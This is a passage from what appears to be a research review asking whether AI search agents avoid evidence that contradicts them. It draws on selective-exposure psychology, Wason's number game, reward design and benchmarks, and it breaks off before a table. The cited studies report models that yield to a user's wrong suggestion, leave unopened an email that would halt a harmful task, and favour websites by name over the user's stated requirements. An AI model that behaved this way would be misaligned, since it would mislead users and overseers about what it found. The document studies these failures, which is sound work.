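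However, training could produce avoidance without any foresight by the agent. Reinforcement learning makes an agent repeat what it did in runs that scored well. If runs in which it skipped contrary pages scored better, it would learn to skip them out of habit, just as an investor might stop checking an account without thinking about why. This kind of avoidance therefore depends on whether any reward used in training is higher when the agent remains uninformed.

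### Rewards for confident answers

The usual reward for search agents has no term for the agent's beliefs. According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), developers mostly train the leading agents with a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that such grading encourages models to guess instead of admitting uncertainty, but even a model that guesses does better with more evidence. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) found that agents trained on the final answer alone sometimes skip searching altogether, which is a more general failure than avoiding contrary evidence.

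Some developers also penalize searching. *SAAS* (2026) subtracts a fixed amount for each unnecessary search in runs that end with a fully correct answer. This gives the agent a reason not to search, and the penalty is the same whether the search would support its answer or contradict it.

Reward models, which score answers during training, usually in place of human raters, are a better candidate. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested gave higher scores to responses that stated high confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and emphatically certain ones only 0.82. Human raters in that study didn't favor emphatic certainty either, but they were biased against hedging.

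Evidence usually makes an agent more confident in whichever answer it ends up with. In the earlier example of an agent with a prior of 0.8, the option of two tests raised its expected confidence in its final answer from 0.8 to 0.8625. A reward that simply rose with justified confidence would therefore encourage the agent to search more, rather than discourage it from reading contrary evidence.

Avoidance requires something more like a threshold. Suppose the same agent answers plainly when it is at least 75% confident and hedges otherwise, and a hedged answer loses 0.1 of the reward. A single test will support the current answer 65% of the time, raising confidence to 0.923, but the agent would have answered plainly anyway. The other 35% of the time, confidence falls to 0.571 and the agent has to hedge. Because it gives the same answer in both cases, the test doesn't improve accuracy, and it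 reduces the reward by 0.035 on average. Kőszegi (2006) described the same effect in people who sort themselves into coarse categories such as "clever". Someone just above the cutoff for a category has little to gain from another test and may be disappointed by the result.

The effect is fragile because an agent that can run a second test after a contrary result gains 0.0625 in accuracy and loses only about 0.016 through hedging. A threshold would therefore mainly discourage agents that look only one step ahead or have almost no budget left. No published experiment seems to have trained agents with and without a hedging penalty and compared how often they open contrary pages.

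### Approval from users

User approval could act as a belief term that favours one particular answer. If users reward an agent for agreeing with them, the agent has a reason to avoid contrary evidence to the extent that it would have to report it. By not looking, the agent could agree without contradicting anything it had read, which is close to moral wiggle room.

Xiao and Yu's result for GPT-5.6 Luna is consistent with this, but Luna may only have been copying the user's suggested name into its queries. A better test would put the same name in every prompt and vary only whether the user hopes it is right. If the agent searched less for alternatives when the user hoped the name was right, copying couldn't be the reason. No such experiment appears to have been published.

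The motive to please users may be weakening. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that current models no longer praise users effusively. However, an agent can stop flattering users and still search for evidence that they are right.

### Facts that would stop the work

Contrary evidence can also create more work for an agent or prevent it from finishing. *AI Revealed Preferences* found that models avoid tedious tasks when they can. An agent that has nearly finished a long report might therefore have a reason not to open a page that would force it to start again, though nobody seems to have tested this. There is more evidence about how agents handle facts that would require them to stop.

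Tafveez's experiment on safety evidence is the most direct test so far. The possibility of cancellation had a large effect on o3, as described earlier, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still inspected in 90% of runs when inspection was free, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 always did. When inspection deducted 60 points, adding a duty to fix problems raised GPT-5.5's inspection rate from 33% to 47%, and to 55% when the duty came with possible cancellation. Someone looking for an excuse not to know would have inspected less often when given that duty.

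o3 also inspected more often when the possible problem was worse, in 15% of runs when it was negligible and 89% when it was severe. Dread has the opposite effect on Kőszegi's patients, who become more reluctant to find out as the possible diagnosis gets worse. These results count against wilful ignorance in most of the models, but the prompt offered inspection as an explicit choice with stated payoffs, whereas an agent doing its own search has to think of looking.

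*SEAM* (2026) tested computer-using agents in a setting closer to ordinary work. The tasks turned out to be harmful because of a fact shown on one of the screens. When that fact was in an email the agent didn't need for the task, agents opened the email in none of the runs in one set-up and in 6% of the runs in another. In eight of the nine runs where an agent opened it, the agent stopped before doing harm. Reading the email therefore usually ended the task, as it would have to for agents to have a motive to avoid it. But the result doesn't show that the agents suspected what the email contained.

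Agents also overlook information that would help them. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), researchers placed the solution to a task where the agent would come across it. Among runs on software problems where agents saw the solution but didn't use it, more than 96% contained no mention of it in the agent's reasoning. If agents can overlook the answer to their own task, then leaving an email unopened is weak evidence that an agent had a motive to avoid reading it.

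*Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image* (Hua, 2026) preregisters a version of the moral wiggle room game designed to separate a language model's motivated avoidance of information from mere inaction, but no results appear to have been published. The model can reveal the payoffs for free before choosing. In a placebo condition, all the payoffs go to the decision-maker, so ignorance provides no moral excuse. A model that merely tends not to click should leave the payoffs hidden equally often in both conditions. Hua predicts no difference, arguing that a language model has no self-image to protect. Even if that is right, it would rule out only one motive, because an agent could still have learned from its training rewards to leave inconvenient pages closed.

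## Choosing which sources to look for and open

If an agent avoids contrary evidence, the sources it looks for and opens should reflect that. Psychologists have studied the same choice in people since the 1950s. They call a preference for sources that agree with one's views "selective exposure", and have run enough experiments to estimate how strong it is and when it reverses.

### How much people prefer sources that agree

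In a typical experiment, participants make a decision or state an opinion. They then see a list of article titles or summaries, usually half on each side, and choose what to read. In an early example, Adams (1961) asked mothers whether heredity or environment does more to shape a child, then let them choose between a speech for each view. Most chose the speech that supported their own view.

*Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants. On average, people preferred sources that agreed with their views by 0.36 standard deviations. This is equivalent to an odds ratio of 1.92 (the exponential of 0.36 × 1.81), so a person choosing between two articles, one from each side, will take the one they agree with about 66% of the time. In an Illinois News Bureau release, Albarracín said that people are willing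 to seek out the other side close to one time in three.

The imbalance is smaller when people can read as many articles as they like. With the same odds ratio, someone who opens half of the disagreeing articles would open 66% of the agreeing ones, or about four agreeing articles for every three disagreeing ones. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* (Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi, 2013) gives the average as 1.92 supporting pieces of information for every disconfirming one, but that ratio holds only when each choice is between a supporting piece and a disconfirming one.

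The average also hides a lot of variation. These are the effect sizes from studies that varied each condition themselves, where a negative number means that people preferred sources that disagreed with them:

| Condition | Larger effect | Smaller or reversed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the view | High: 0.43 | Low: 0.15 |
| Subject touches the person's values | Yes: 0.80 | No: 0.33 |
| Closed-mindedness | High: 0.69 | Low: 0.11 |
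| Confidence in the view | Low: 0.53 | High: 0.19 |
| Quality of the disagreeing sources | High: 0.38 | Low: 0.13 |
| Which sources help more with the task | Agreeing: 0.54 | Disagreeing: −0.39 |

Hart and colleagues explain the pattern by two motives, defending one's view and getting the right answer. The bottom row is the best evidence for the second motive. People who expect to debate a question, for example, often choose to read the other side because they will have to answer it. The row on quality fits the first motive better. Someone who only wanted the truth would be drawn to an expert who disagreed, yet the preference for agreement was larger when the disagreeing sources were experts. (In most of these studies the agreeing sources were better too, which muddies the comparison.)

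The row on confidence is hard to reconcile with the argument that choosing friendly sources is rational. In Che and Mierendorff's model, confident readers should consult their own side and uncertain readers should often start with the other side. People tend to do the reverse, favouring their own side most when they doubt their view, as if to protect it.

People's preference for sources that agree with them depends on how many they are offered and whether they choose them one at a time. Fischer and colleagues (2008) found that participants offered one article from each side preferred the one that disagreed with them (−0.39), while participants offered ten articles preferred those that agreed (0.46). In an experiment by Jonas and colleagues (2001), the preference for agreement was stronger when participants chose their reading one piece at a time (1.25) than when they chose it all at once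 (0.40). A web search agent usually works through a long list of results step by step, which resembles the conditions where participants were most one-sided.

However, most of this research concerns people who have already made up their minds. Chaxel and colleagues studied people who were still considering ordinary purchases, such as a camera or a hotel stay. Participants moved an unmarked slider to show which way they were leaning, then chose which user reviews to read. In three experiments, they showed no preference for reviews that supported their leaning. The third experiment also tested participants after they had decided, and found the usual preference for supporting reviews. But participants interpreted the reviews in favour of their leaning both before and after the decision.

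Other researchers have found one-sided search before a final decision, but mostly in studies that first asked participants for a preliminary decision, which may already feel like a commitment. An agent that is still searching hasn't given its answer yet. If it resembled Chaxel's shoppers, it would look at sources on both sides evenly but be biased in how it evaluated them.

### A user who suggests the wrong author

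Xiao and Yu designed their experiments to separate these two failures. On the real web, nobody can list all the evidence an agent might have found, and the agent may have learned the answer in training. So they wrote a program that generates small fictional worlds, each with a question, a correct answer and 19 to 29 very short documents. The program labels every document with the answer it supports. The agent can't see the labels, but the researchers can use them to check whether contrary evidence surfaced and whether the agent opened it.

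In one world, the agent has to find out who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three first-hand records from the time name Dagny Vantiel, who is the correct author. Three later records credit Maren Corvane, and the remaining documents are irrelevant. The agent can search by keyword, which returns the titles and snippets of up to three documents, or open a document in full. It can make eight tool calls in total, after which it has to answer.

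In the main comparison, the user either asks only the question or adds that they believe the answer is Corvane. The user also says they are unsure and asks the agent to check, so the task includes looking for contrary evidence. Xiao and Yu ran ten models on 200 such worlds, with and without the suggestion. A language model from a different family graded each answer.

The wrong suggestion reduced accuracy in six models. The table shows where each model failed to find or use the contrary evidence (documents naming the correct author). Each arrow goes from the result without the suggestion to the result with it. The last column shows how often the agent still gave the wrong name in runs where it opened a contrary document.

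| Model | Accuracy lost (pp) | Surfaced (%) | Opened (%) | Wrong name after opening (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0 → 20.5 | 75.5 → 20.5 | 19 → 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5 → 34.5 | 75.5 → 33.0 | 1 → 0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5 → 66.0 | 58.0 → 25.5 | 2 → 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5 → 75.0 | 74.5 → 67.5 | 23 → 45 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5 → 75.3 | 75.5 → 73.7 | 1 → 25 |
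| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3 → 75.4 | 75.3 → 74.4 | 5 → 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | 75.5 → 75.5 | 73.5 → 75.0 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None detected | 79.5 → 80.5 | 76.5 → 78.0 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | None detected | 77.0 → 79.0 | 76.5 → 77.0 | 0 → 0 |

Xiao and Yu left the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, out of this comparison because it often returned an empty answer, about twice as often without the suggestion as with it.

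In most runs, the two OpenAI models never saw the contrary evidence. When they did, they nearly always opened it and usually accepted it. Sol opened a contrary document in 66 of the runs with the wrong suggestion, and it never gave the wrong name in those 66. Its failures came almost entirely from what it searched for. Sol is the stronger of the two models, so low capability can't be the whole explanation.

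Of all the models, Qwen3-Next comes closest to the agent that sees the headline "takings down a fifth" and doesn't click. It usually had contrary evidence in its results and didn't open it. When a contrary document surfaced, it opened one in 77% of runs without the suggestion and 39% with it.

Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax generally found and opened the evidence but were more likely to reject it, as Chaxel's shoppers might have done. MiniMax also opened slightly less of the evidence. The other three Claude models searched and answered about as well with the wrong suggestion as without it. A single "avoidance rate" for search agents would mean little, because the same kind of prompt produced three different failures and sometimes none.

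### Copying, trusting and skimming

Luna and Sol may have just copied the suggested name into their queries, and the traces support this. With the suggestion, the share of queries containing the wrong candidate's name rose from 14% to 79% for Luna and from 15% to 68% for Sol. The search tool returns only three documents, and each world has exactly three that support the wrong candidate, so a query that includes "Maren Corvane" might return nothing else. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that they can't distinguish a preference for evidence that agrees with the user from repetition of the user's words.

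Copying the name into the search explains why a page of results was one-sided, but it doesn't fully explain why the agent didn't correct this with another search. Luna found contrary evidence in 76% of runs when the user named nobody, so searching again without the name would probably have worked. The budget of eight calls left room for another search. An instruction to look for contrary evidence restored most of Sol's accuracy within the same budget, so a shortage of tool calls didn't keep these agents from looking further.

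Another possible explanation is that the agents trusted the user. When the user suggested the correct author, accuracy rose by 2.0 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Luna gained the most from correct suggestions and lost the most from wrong ones, as we would expect if it treated the user as well informed. An agent with good reason to trust a user can sensibly search less, but this user had just said they weren't sure.

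Asking an agent to state a hypothesis before searching changed accuracy by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and the only change large enough to detect was an improvement, in GLM-5. If the agents were defending their own beliefs, stating a hypothesis should have lowered accuracy similarly. This is a weak test, though, because no agent can know who wrote a fictional set of tables. The agents probably had little confidence in their guesses, which may not have named either candidate. Agents could find it much harder to give up a guess about the real world that their training supports.

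The nine-word snippets complicate the result on opening, because they show about half of a typical document, which has only 17 or 18 words. Qwen3-Next may have learned what a contrary document claimed without opening it. If so, it used that information poorly, since its accuracy fell by 34 points. On the real web, a snippet is a tiny part of a page, so an agent that didn't open the page would miss far more of its content.

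Xiao and Yu's measure also differs from the one psychologists use. It counts only whether the agent opened a disagreeing source, whereas Hart and colleagues compared how often people chose agreeing and disagreeing sources. An agent that accepted the name the user suggested and then opened fewer documents of every kind would score badly without favouring either side. To show that Qwen3-Next was selective, we would also need to know how often it opened the documents that supported the suggested name.

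### Whichever result comes first

An agent can also get its first idea of the answer from the search results. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu asked who directed the fictional Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents correctly name Ines Ashdown, and two name Maren Morrow. The agent's first search always returned one document for each name and one irrelevant document. The conditions differed only in whether the Ashdown document or the Morrow document came first. The agent had three tool calls, enough to search once and open both.

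Putting the wrong document first made nine of the ten models more likely to give the wrong answer. The increase ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 to 66.0 for MiniMax. The tenth model, Fable 5, had too many missing answers to measure the effect. The three Claude models that had resisted the user's suggestion were affected too, by 15.0 points for Sonnet 5, 16.5 for Sonnet 4.6 and 26.0 for Opus 5. GLM-5's small increase is weak evidence that it resists the effect, because it refused to choose an answer in 89% of these runs.

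The effect nearly vanished when the agents didn't have to search. Xiao and Yu put all five relevant documents into the prompt, again varying which came first. Only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect, of 7.5 points. One possible explanation is that searching itself makes agents one-sided, much as people are more one-sided when they choose their reading piece by piece.

But the two conditions also differ in the evidence they provide. An agent that searches once and opens both documents has one that supports Ashdown and one that supports Morrow. With nothing else to go on, it may as well believe the first. An agent given all five documents can see that three support Ashdown and two support Morrow. It also has the full texts without using calls to open them. Xiao and Yu accept that the comparison covers the whole situation and can't isolate the act of searching. A better test would give the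 searching agent enough calls to find all five documents, or give the other agent only the two.

The order of results also caused errors in different ways in the two models. When the correct document came second, Opus 5 opened it in only 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong name in those runs, but it did in roughly 40% of the others. MiniMax opened the correct document in 181 runs but still gave the wrong name in 66% of those.

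Opus 5's failure to open the second document isn't necessarily avoidance. An agent that opens only the top result before answering would skip the second even if the two agreed. Searching this way is hasty but doesn't favor either side, and it lets whoever orders the results determine the answer.

In a longer search, an early document can also influence what the agent looks for next. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, using a publicly available Deep Research agent on 36 tasks whose documents supported or opposed a claim. They compared paired runs that started with the same query and documents, but ranked the supporting documents first in one run and the opposing documents first in the other.

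By the fourth round of searching, the two runs had different queries in 63.9% of pairs and had selected different sequences of documents in 75.0%. Xiao and colleagues scored each document from −1 (opposing) to 1 (supporting), and after two documents the average score of what the agent had read differed by 0.58 between the two rankings. Some of this divergence came directly from the search interface, which the study had replaced with one that selected documents with known probabilities. But the agent wrote its own queries, so it was reacting to what it had read. The figures don't show whether its later queries favoured the side it had read first or the opposing side.

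### Who is speaking

An agent's choice of sources can depend on who published them as well as what they say. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlet names, asking which story had the higher journalistic standards. If only the content mattered, the models should not have chosen any outlet more often than another. The larger models strongly preferred some outlets and largely agreed on which ones.

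Khan and colleagues then used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same event. Each model had to pick one of the three articles. Most models picked right-leaning articles less often than the others, and showing the outlets' names widened the gap. When the researchers swapped the names, models picked articles from right-leaning outlets much more often under the names of left-leaning or centrist ones, so they were responding to the label more than to the article. Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference.

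Some of the models' source preferences reflect good judgement. When asked to recommend research papers, the models picked the one labelled as from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health topics, but only 19% of the time for computer vision. A reader who knew nothing else about the papers might do the same. Other preferences are harder to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its social media handle.

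These models chose among articles that the researchers gave them. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write their own queries and choose products, hotels and research papers from live web results. They compared items that met exactly the same requirements from the user's request, and rotated each list so that every item appeared in every position. All twelve models favoured some websites and avoided others.

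Agents often followed their site preferences even when this conflicted with the user's request. Song and colleagues looked at pairs of items from which the agent chose exactly one, where one item met one fewer requirement than the other. The typical model chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better item came from a shunned one, but only 2% of the time when the sites were reversed. In a test that swapped only the site names on a pair of products, GPT-5.6 Luna was 27 percentage points more likely to choose the same product when it carried the preferred name.

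Missing information explains part of this preference. When a listing gave no price, some agents sensibly reasoned that the preferred retailer is usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both listings weakened the preference in all five models tested. But those models still chose the preferred retailer between 59% and 94% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

Song and colleagues also showed how such a habit can arise. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products labelled with invented shop names. In one version, a particular shop had the better product in 80% of the training examples. The trained models chose that shop 70–75% of the time even when the two products were equally good. The training had rewarded only good choices, but the models learned to use the shop's name as a shortcut. An agent could learn to skip a certain kind of website in the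 same way, without any motive to avoid its content.

A preference for official sources can look just like avoidance. An agent that trusts official websites will read the council's reports on Harbour Street and ignore the traders' association. If it already believes the closure did no harm, it will seem to be protecting that belief. We could tell the difference by having the user suggest instead that the closure ruined the shops. An avoidant agent should then turn to the traders' page, while an agent that merely prefers official sources will keep reading the council's reports.

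## Testing only the cases a hypothesis predicts

An agent that trusts all sources equally still has to decide what to look up. Suppose it thinks that closing a street to cars helps trade only where there are plenty of cafés. It could run a positive test, which checks a case where the hypothesis predicts an effect, by looking up closed streets with plenty of cafés. It could also run a negative test, which checks a case where the hypothesis predicts no effect, by looking up closed streets without cafés. People mostly run positive tests, and a number game from 1960 shows how this can stop them from finding a mistake.

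### A game with three numbers

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to find it. They could write down any other three numbers, with a reason for choosing them, and Wason would say whether they fitted the rule. The students were supposed to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

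Suppose a player, Ben, guesses that each number must be two more than the last. He tries 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24, and then 1, 3, 5 to check odd numbers. He gets a yes each time, announces his rule and learns that it's wrong. The correct rule is that the numbers must be in increasing order. More tests of this kind wouldn't have helped, because any three numbers that go up in twos also fit that rule.

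Carla also starts with 8, 10, 12, but then she tries 2, 4, 7, which should fail if her guess is right. The answer is yes, so she has to drop the guess after two tests. She now suspects that the numbers only have to increase. She tries 7, 4, 2, expecting a no, and gets one. After a few more tests she announces the correct rule.

A negative test doesn't always help. If Carla had tried 6, 4, 2 to test her first guess, the answer would have been no, as she expected, and she would have kept the wrong guess. She needed three numbers that didn't fit her guess but did fit the real rule.

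Six of the students announced the right rule first time, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. For each student, Wason calculated the ratio of triples that were incompatible with the student's stated reasons to triples that were compatible. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the students who were right first time and 0.24 for those who were wrong. Fifteen of the 22 had tried no incompatible triples. The students who got it wrong also stopped earlier, after 3.7 triples on average, compared with 8 for those who got it right.

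Students didn't always change their approach after Wason told them their rule was wrong. In more than half of cases, the student's next triple still fitted the rule he had just rejected. Three students announced the same rule again in different words, apparently thinking it was new.

Wason considered some more innocent explanations. Students used to number puzzles might have assumed that only one rule could fit 2, 4, 6, which would have left nothing to test. But nine students announced at least two wrong rules, and by the second they knew that other rules were possible. Students might also have found it easier to announce a rule and have the experimenter judge it than to test it themselves. Wason thought this unlikely because a negative test is easy to run, though announcing a rule was easy too.

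### When positive tests are the right ones

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, pointed out that Ben's strategy fails only because Wason chose a rule broader than the guess that 2, 4, 6 suggests. Suppose the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", which is narrower. Ben's 1, 3, 5 would have got a no, showing him that his guess was wrong. Carla's 2, 4, 7 would also have got a no, but her guess predicted that. No negative test could have revealed her mistake, because any triple that breaks her guess also breaks the narrower rule.

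They apply the same reasoning to a manufacturer who thinks that television adverts are what sells its products:

| True rule compared with the guess | Numbers (guess: each is two more than the last) | Adverts (guess: television works) | Tests that can expose the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broader | Any increasing numbers | Any visual advert works | Negative only |
| Narrower | Consecutive even numbers | Only prime-time television works | Positive only |
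| Overlapping | Three even numbers | Humorous adverts work | Either |

"Looking for disconfirmation" can therefore mean testing cases where you predict a no, or testing the cases most likely to prove you wrong. These are the same in Wason's game, but not in general.

Someone with a hypothesis usually can't tell whether it is too broad or too narrow. Klayman and Ha show that positive tests are still more likely to expose an error when what the hypothesis predicts is rare and the hypothesis covers about the right number of cases. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 have a disease, and a doctor's rule picks out 50 people, 30 of whom have it. Checking someone the rule picked out will expose an error 40% of the time (20 in 50), compared with about 2% (20 in 950) for someone it didn't pick out. In Wason's game the guess is much too narrow, because about a sixth of all triples are in increasing order but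 hardly any go up in twos.

A player who has only seen 2, 4, 6 can't know that. Suppose the player thinks three rules are equally likely: going up in twos, consecutive even numbers, and any increasing numbers. Testing 1, 3, 5 will show whether the rule is consecutive even numbers, and testing 2, 4, 7 will show whether it is any increasing numbers. Either test raises the player's chance of naming the right rule from 1/3 to 2/3, and running both identifies the rule. Ben was right to try 1, 3, 5, but he should have run a test that could distinguish his rule from a broader one before announcing it.

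### Why a positive test isn't necessarily avoidance

The game has some advantages for studying avoidance. Every test takes about the same effort, so effort doesn't explain why Ben chose one triple over another. The experimenter also knows the right answer and can see which tests would have revealed it.

But Ben didn't turn down any information that he knew would count against him. His guess could have failed on 1, 3, 5, and he would have accepted the result. Under the behavioural definition, his search counts as avoidance only if it is one-sided in a way that expected usefulness doesn't explain. His first positive tests were useful given what he knew. A tenth would have been nearly worthless, and a player who keeps running them is searching badly, but even that player may not have thought of a broader rule.

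An experiment by Tweney and colleagues (1980), which Klayman and Ha describe, supports this more innocent explanation. The experimenters replaced "yes" and "no" with two made-up labels, DAX for triples in increasing order and MED for all others. Participants did much better, even though they ran fewer negative tests than usual. They treated DAX and MED as two separate rules and ran positive tests on each, so they tried triples they would otherwise have ignored. If they had been protecting a favourite guess, new labels probably wouldn't have helped so much.

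Positive testing is riskier in a web search than in Wason's number game. In the game, the experimenter answers truthfully, so a player's positive test can get a "no". A search engine mostly returns pages that match the wording of the query, so an agent's positive test is much less likely to come back negative. Players also look for a general rule, whereas search agents often look for a single fact, such as who wrote a book. Researchers can therefore use the game to study how a model chooses its tests, but not how it responds to a page that contradicts its hypothesis.

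### How language models play

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted the game for eight language models and ran three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, making eleven settings. Each setting had 80 games of 45 turns. In every turn, the model stated its current guess, proposed three numbers and was told whether they fitted the hidden rule. It got no feedback on its guess. A game counted as solved if the model stated the right rule at any point.

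The starting numbers always fitted at least four rules, any of which could be the hidden one. In −9, 55, −71, for example, all the numbers are odd, the middle number is the largest, at least one is a multiple of three, and there are both positive and negative numbers.

The researchers counted a test as incompatible if the three numbers did not fit the guess the model had just stated. The last column gives the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests, counted up to the first correct guess if there was one.

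| Model | Reasoning | Games solved (of 80) | Solved before any test | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 5 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 17 | 7 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 18 | 14 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-14B | On | 27 | 10 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 26 | 18 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 33 | 12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | Off | 9 | 9 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Off | 17 | 4 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | On | 28 | 6 | 0.32 |
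| QwQ-32B | On | 40 | 9 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | On | 58 | 7 | 0.66 |

Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%, and compatible tests outnumbered incompatible ones in every setting. GPT-4o solved nine games, all with its opening guess, so testing never helped it solve one.

Settings with higher ratios tended to solve more games, both with and without reasoning. (This comparison also includes runs with prompts designed to reduce the bias.) But when the researchers switched on reasoning in the three Qwen3 models, all three solved more games even though their ratios fell, meaning they tested their guesses in a more one-sided way. They also wrote more than a hundred times as much text per turn. This result complicates the explanation that models fail because they don't try to prove themselves wrong.

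The improvement came mainly from games the models solved after they had started testing. Turning reasoning on raised the number of these games from 4 to 17 for Qwen3-14B and from 8 to 21 for Qwen3-32B. Opening guesses got slightly worse in the two larger models. Reasoning seems to have helped the models work out which rules fitted the answers they had received, even though they didn't choose more incompatible tests.

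Some of the fall in the ratio may not reflect a change of strategy. The measure counts any triple that breaks the stated guess, whether or not it was chosen for that purpose. A model that writes down three numbers without reasoning about them will sometimes break its own rule by accident, which lowers the ratio and makes the model seem more willing to test its guess than it is.

Klayman and Ha's objection applies to the ratio too. Suppose a game starts with −27, 8, 27 and the model guesses "exactly two odd numbers". If the hidden rule is "at least one odd number", the model needs an incompatible test such as 1, 2, 4 to find its mistake. If the rule is "all cube numbers", a compatible test such as 1, 2, 3 will expose the mistake, while almost any incompatible test will get the "no" that the model expects. Both rules were in the test set. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection and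 reply that their rules are generally broad, but they didn't check turn by turn whether the model's guess was too narrow.

Another of their experiments gives a better clue to the cause. They gave the three Qwen3 models, with reasoning on, a list of rules that fitted the starting numbers and told them that each was equally likely. With only four tests per game, the models solved 69–79% of games, and their ratios rose to between 0.55 and 1.00 without their being told to test differently. The list made the game much easier, so the success rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones. But the rise in the ratios makes it more likely that the models had been short of other ideas than that they had been reluctant to find out they were wrong. If they had been reluctant, a list of alternatives shouldn't have made them run so many more tests that would fail if their own guess was right.

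The choice of tests still matters, since prompts and fine-tuning that encouraged the models to look for counterexamples generally helped those that reason step by step. But one-sided testing can't be the only thing limiting these models' performance.

### Newer models and narrower guesses

All the models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, so the success rates are weak evidence of what current models can do. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) tested twelve models, most of them newer, on a version of Wason's game with words instead of numbers. A model might see three vertebrates when the hidden category is "animal". It then has up to 20 turns to propose other sets of three things and guess the category. The examples come from a small part of the category, so the model's first guess will usually be too narrow, as in the original game. GPT-5-Mini labelled how each guess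 related to the real category. For nearly every model, the guess was too narrow in more than half of the testing turns, which makes a preference for positive tests easier to criticise.

GPT-5.2-Chat did best, solving 75% of its 100 games, and 27% of its tests were positive. The models without step-by-step reasoning solved 33–41%, and 66–82% of their tests were positive. So the stronger reasoning models here ran more negative tests, unlike the Qwen3 models in the number game. But the models compared here differ in much more than whether they reason. Two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, did worse than all the models without reasoning.

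The difficulty of the category may also explain part of the link between positive testing and failure. Models did worst when the category was "artifact", which covers things as different as churches and guitars, and they also ran the most positive tests there. Testing items outside a guess is hard without some idea of what else might belong to the category.

Models that gave up disproved guesses still struggled to think of the right one. GPT-OSS-20B disproved its current guess with 59% of its tests, compared with 50% for GPT-5.2-Chat, yet GPT-OSS-20B solved fewer games. When GPT-5.2-Chat failed, it had often turned to the wrong kind of idea. In 92% of its failed games, it made at least one guess about the words themselves, such as how they were spelled. Bertolazzi and colleagues found the same habit in nearly all the failed games of GLM-5, another strong model.

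## Staying with a search path already begun

An agent can also continue an unproductive search before it has formed any hypothesis. Suppose it starts on the Harbour Street question by searching for parking revenue, and every result is about a Harbour Street in another town. The agent has no view yet on whether the closure hurt the shops, and these pages wouldn't support one, but it might still open them instead of changing its query.

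Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, call this "inertia bias". The agent is attached to its own action rather than to a belief, so its treatment of a page depends on how it got there, not on which answer the page supports. Inertia also differs from sycophancy, because no user is urging the agent on. It isn't avoidance under the behavioural definition, since it favours no answer, but it can hide contrary evidence just as well, because an agent that spends all its tool calls on parking never reaches the traders.

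### What earlier work should count for

Economists call money or effort that can't be recovered a sunk cost, and say it shouldn't affect later decisions. Failed searches are sunk costs, but they are also evidence. Suppose the answer lies on one of two equally likely paths, and a search turns up something useful 30% of the time on the right path and never on the wrong one. After one fruitless search, the chance that the agent is on the right path falls from 50% to 41%, so the other path is now more likely to be right. After ten fruitless searches, the chance is below 3%.

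People often stay with a failing choice they made themselves. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw had participants fund one division of a company and later divide more money between two. They were most likely to keep backing a failing division if they had chosen it themselves. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave a version of this task to OpenAI's o4-mini. With $20 million to divide, the model gave a failing division $4.65 million if it had made the original choice, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B either. Mentioning an earlier investment changed the model's choices by less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 35 in people.

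But these were written scenarios that described how badly the old course was going. A search agent has to infer this from its own results, so the scenarios are weak evidence of how it will behave.

### The same results, with and without a query

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called IBIS to test this in search. They had a language model write factual questions and a search query for each, ran the queries on Google, and asked three people to judge from the titles and snippets what an agent should do next. They kept only the cases where all three agreed. In 245 cases the results were clearly irrelevant and the agent should search again. In another 209, at least one page looked worth opening.

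Each model received every case in two versions. In one, the model's own turn contained a search call, and the results followed. In the other, the same results appeared in the user's message as outside information, with no sign that the model had searched. Both versions ended with the same reminder to consider whether the pages would help and, if not, to adjust the query and search again.

In this table, each arrow goes from the version with the model's "own" query to the version with outside information:

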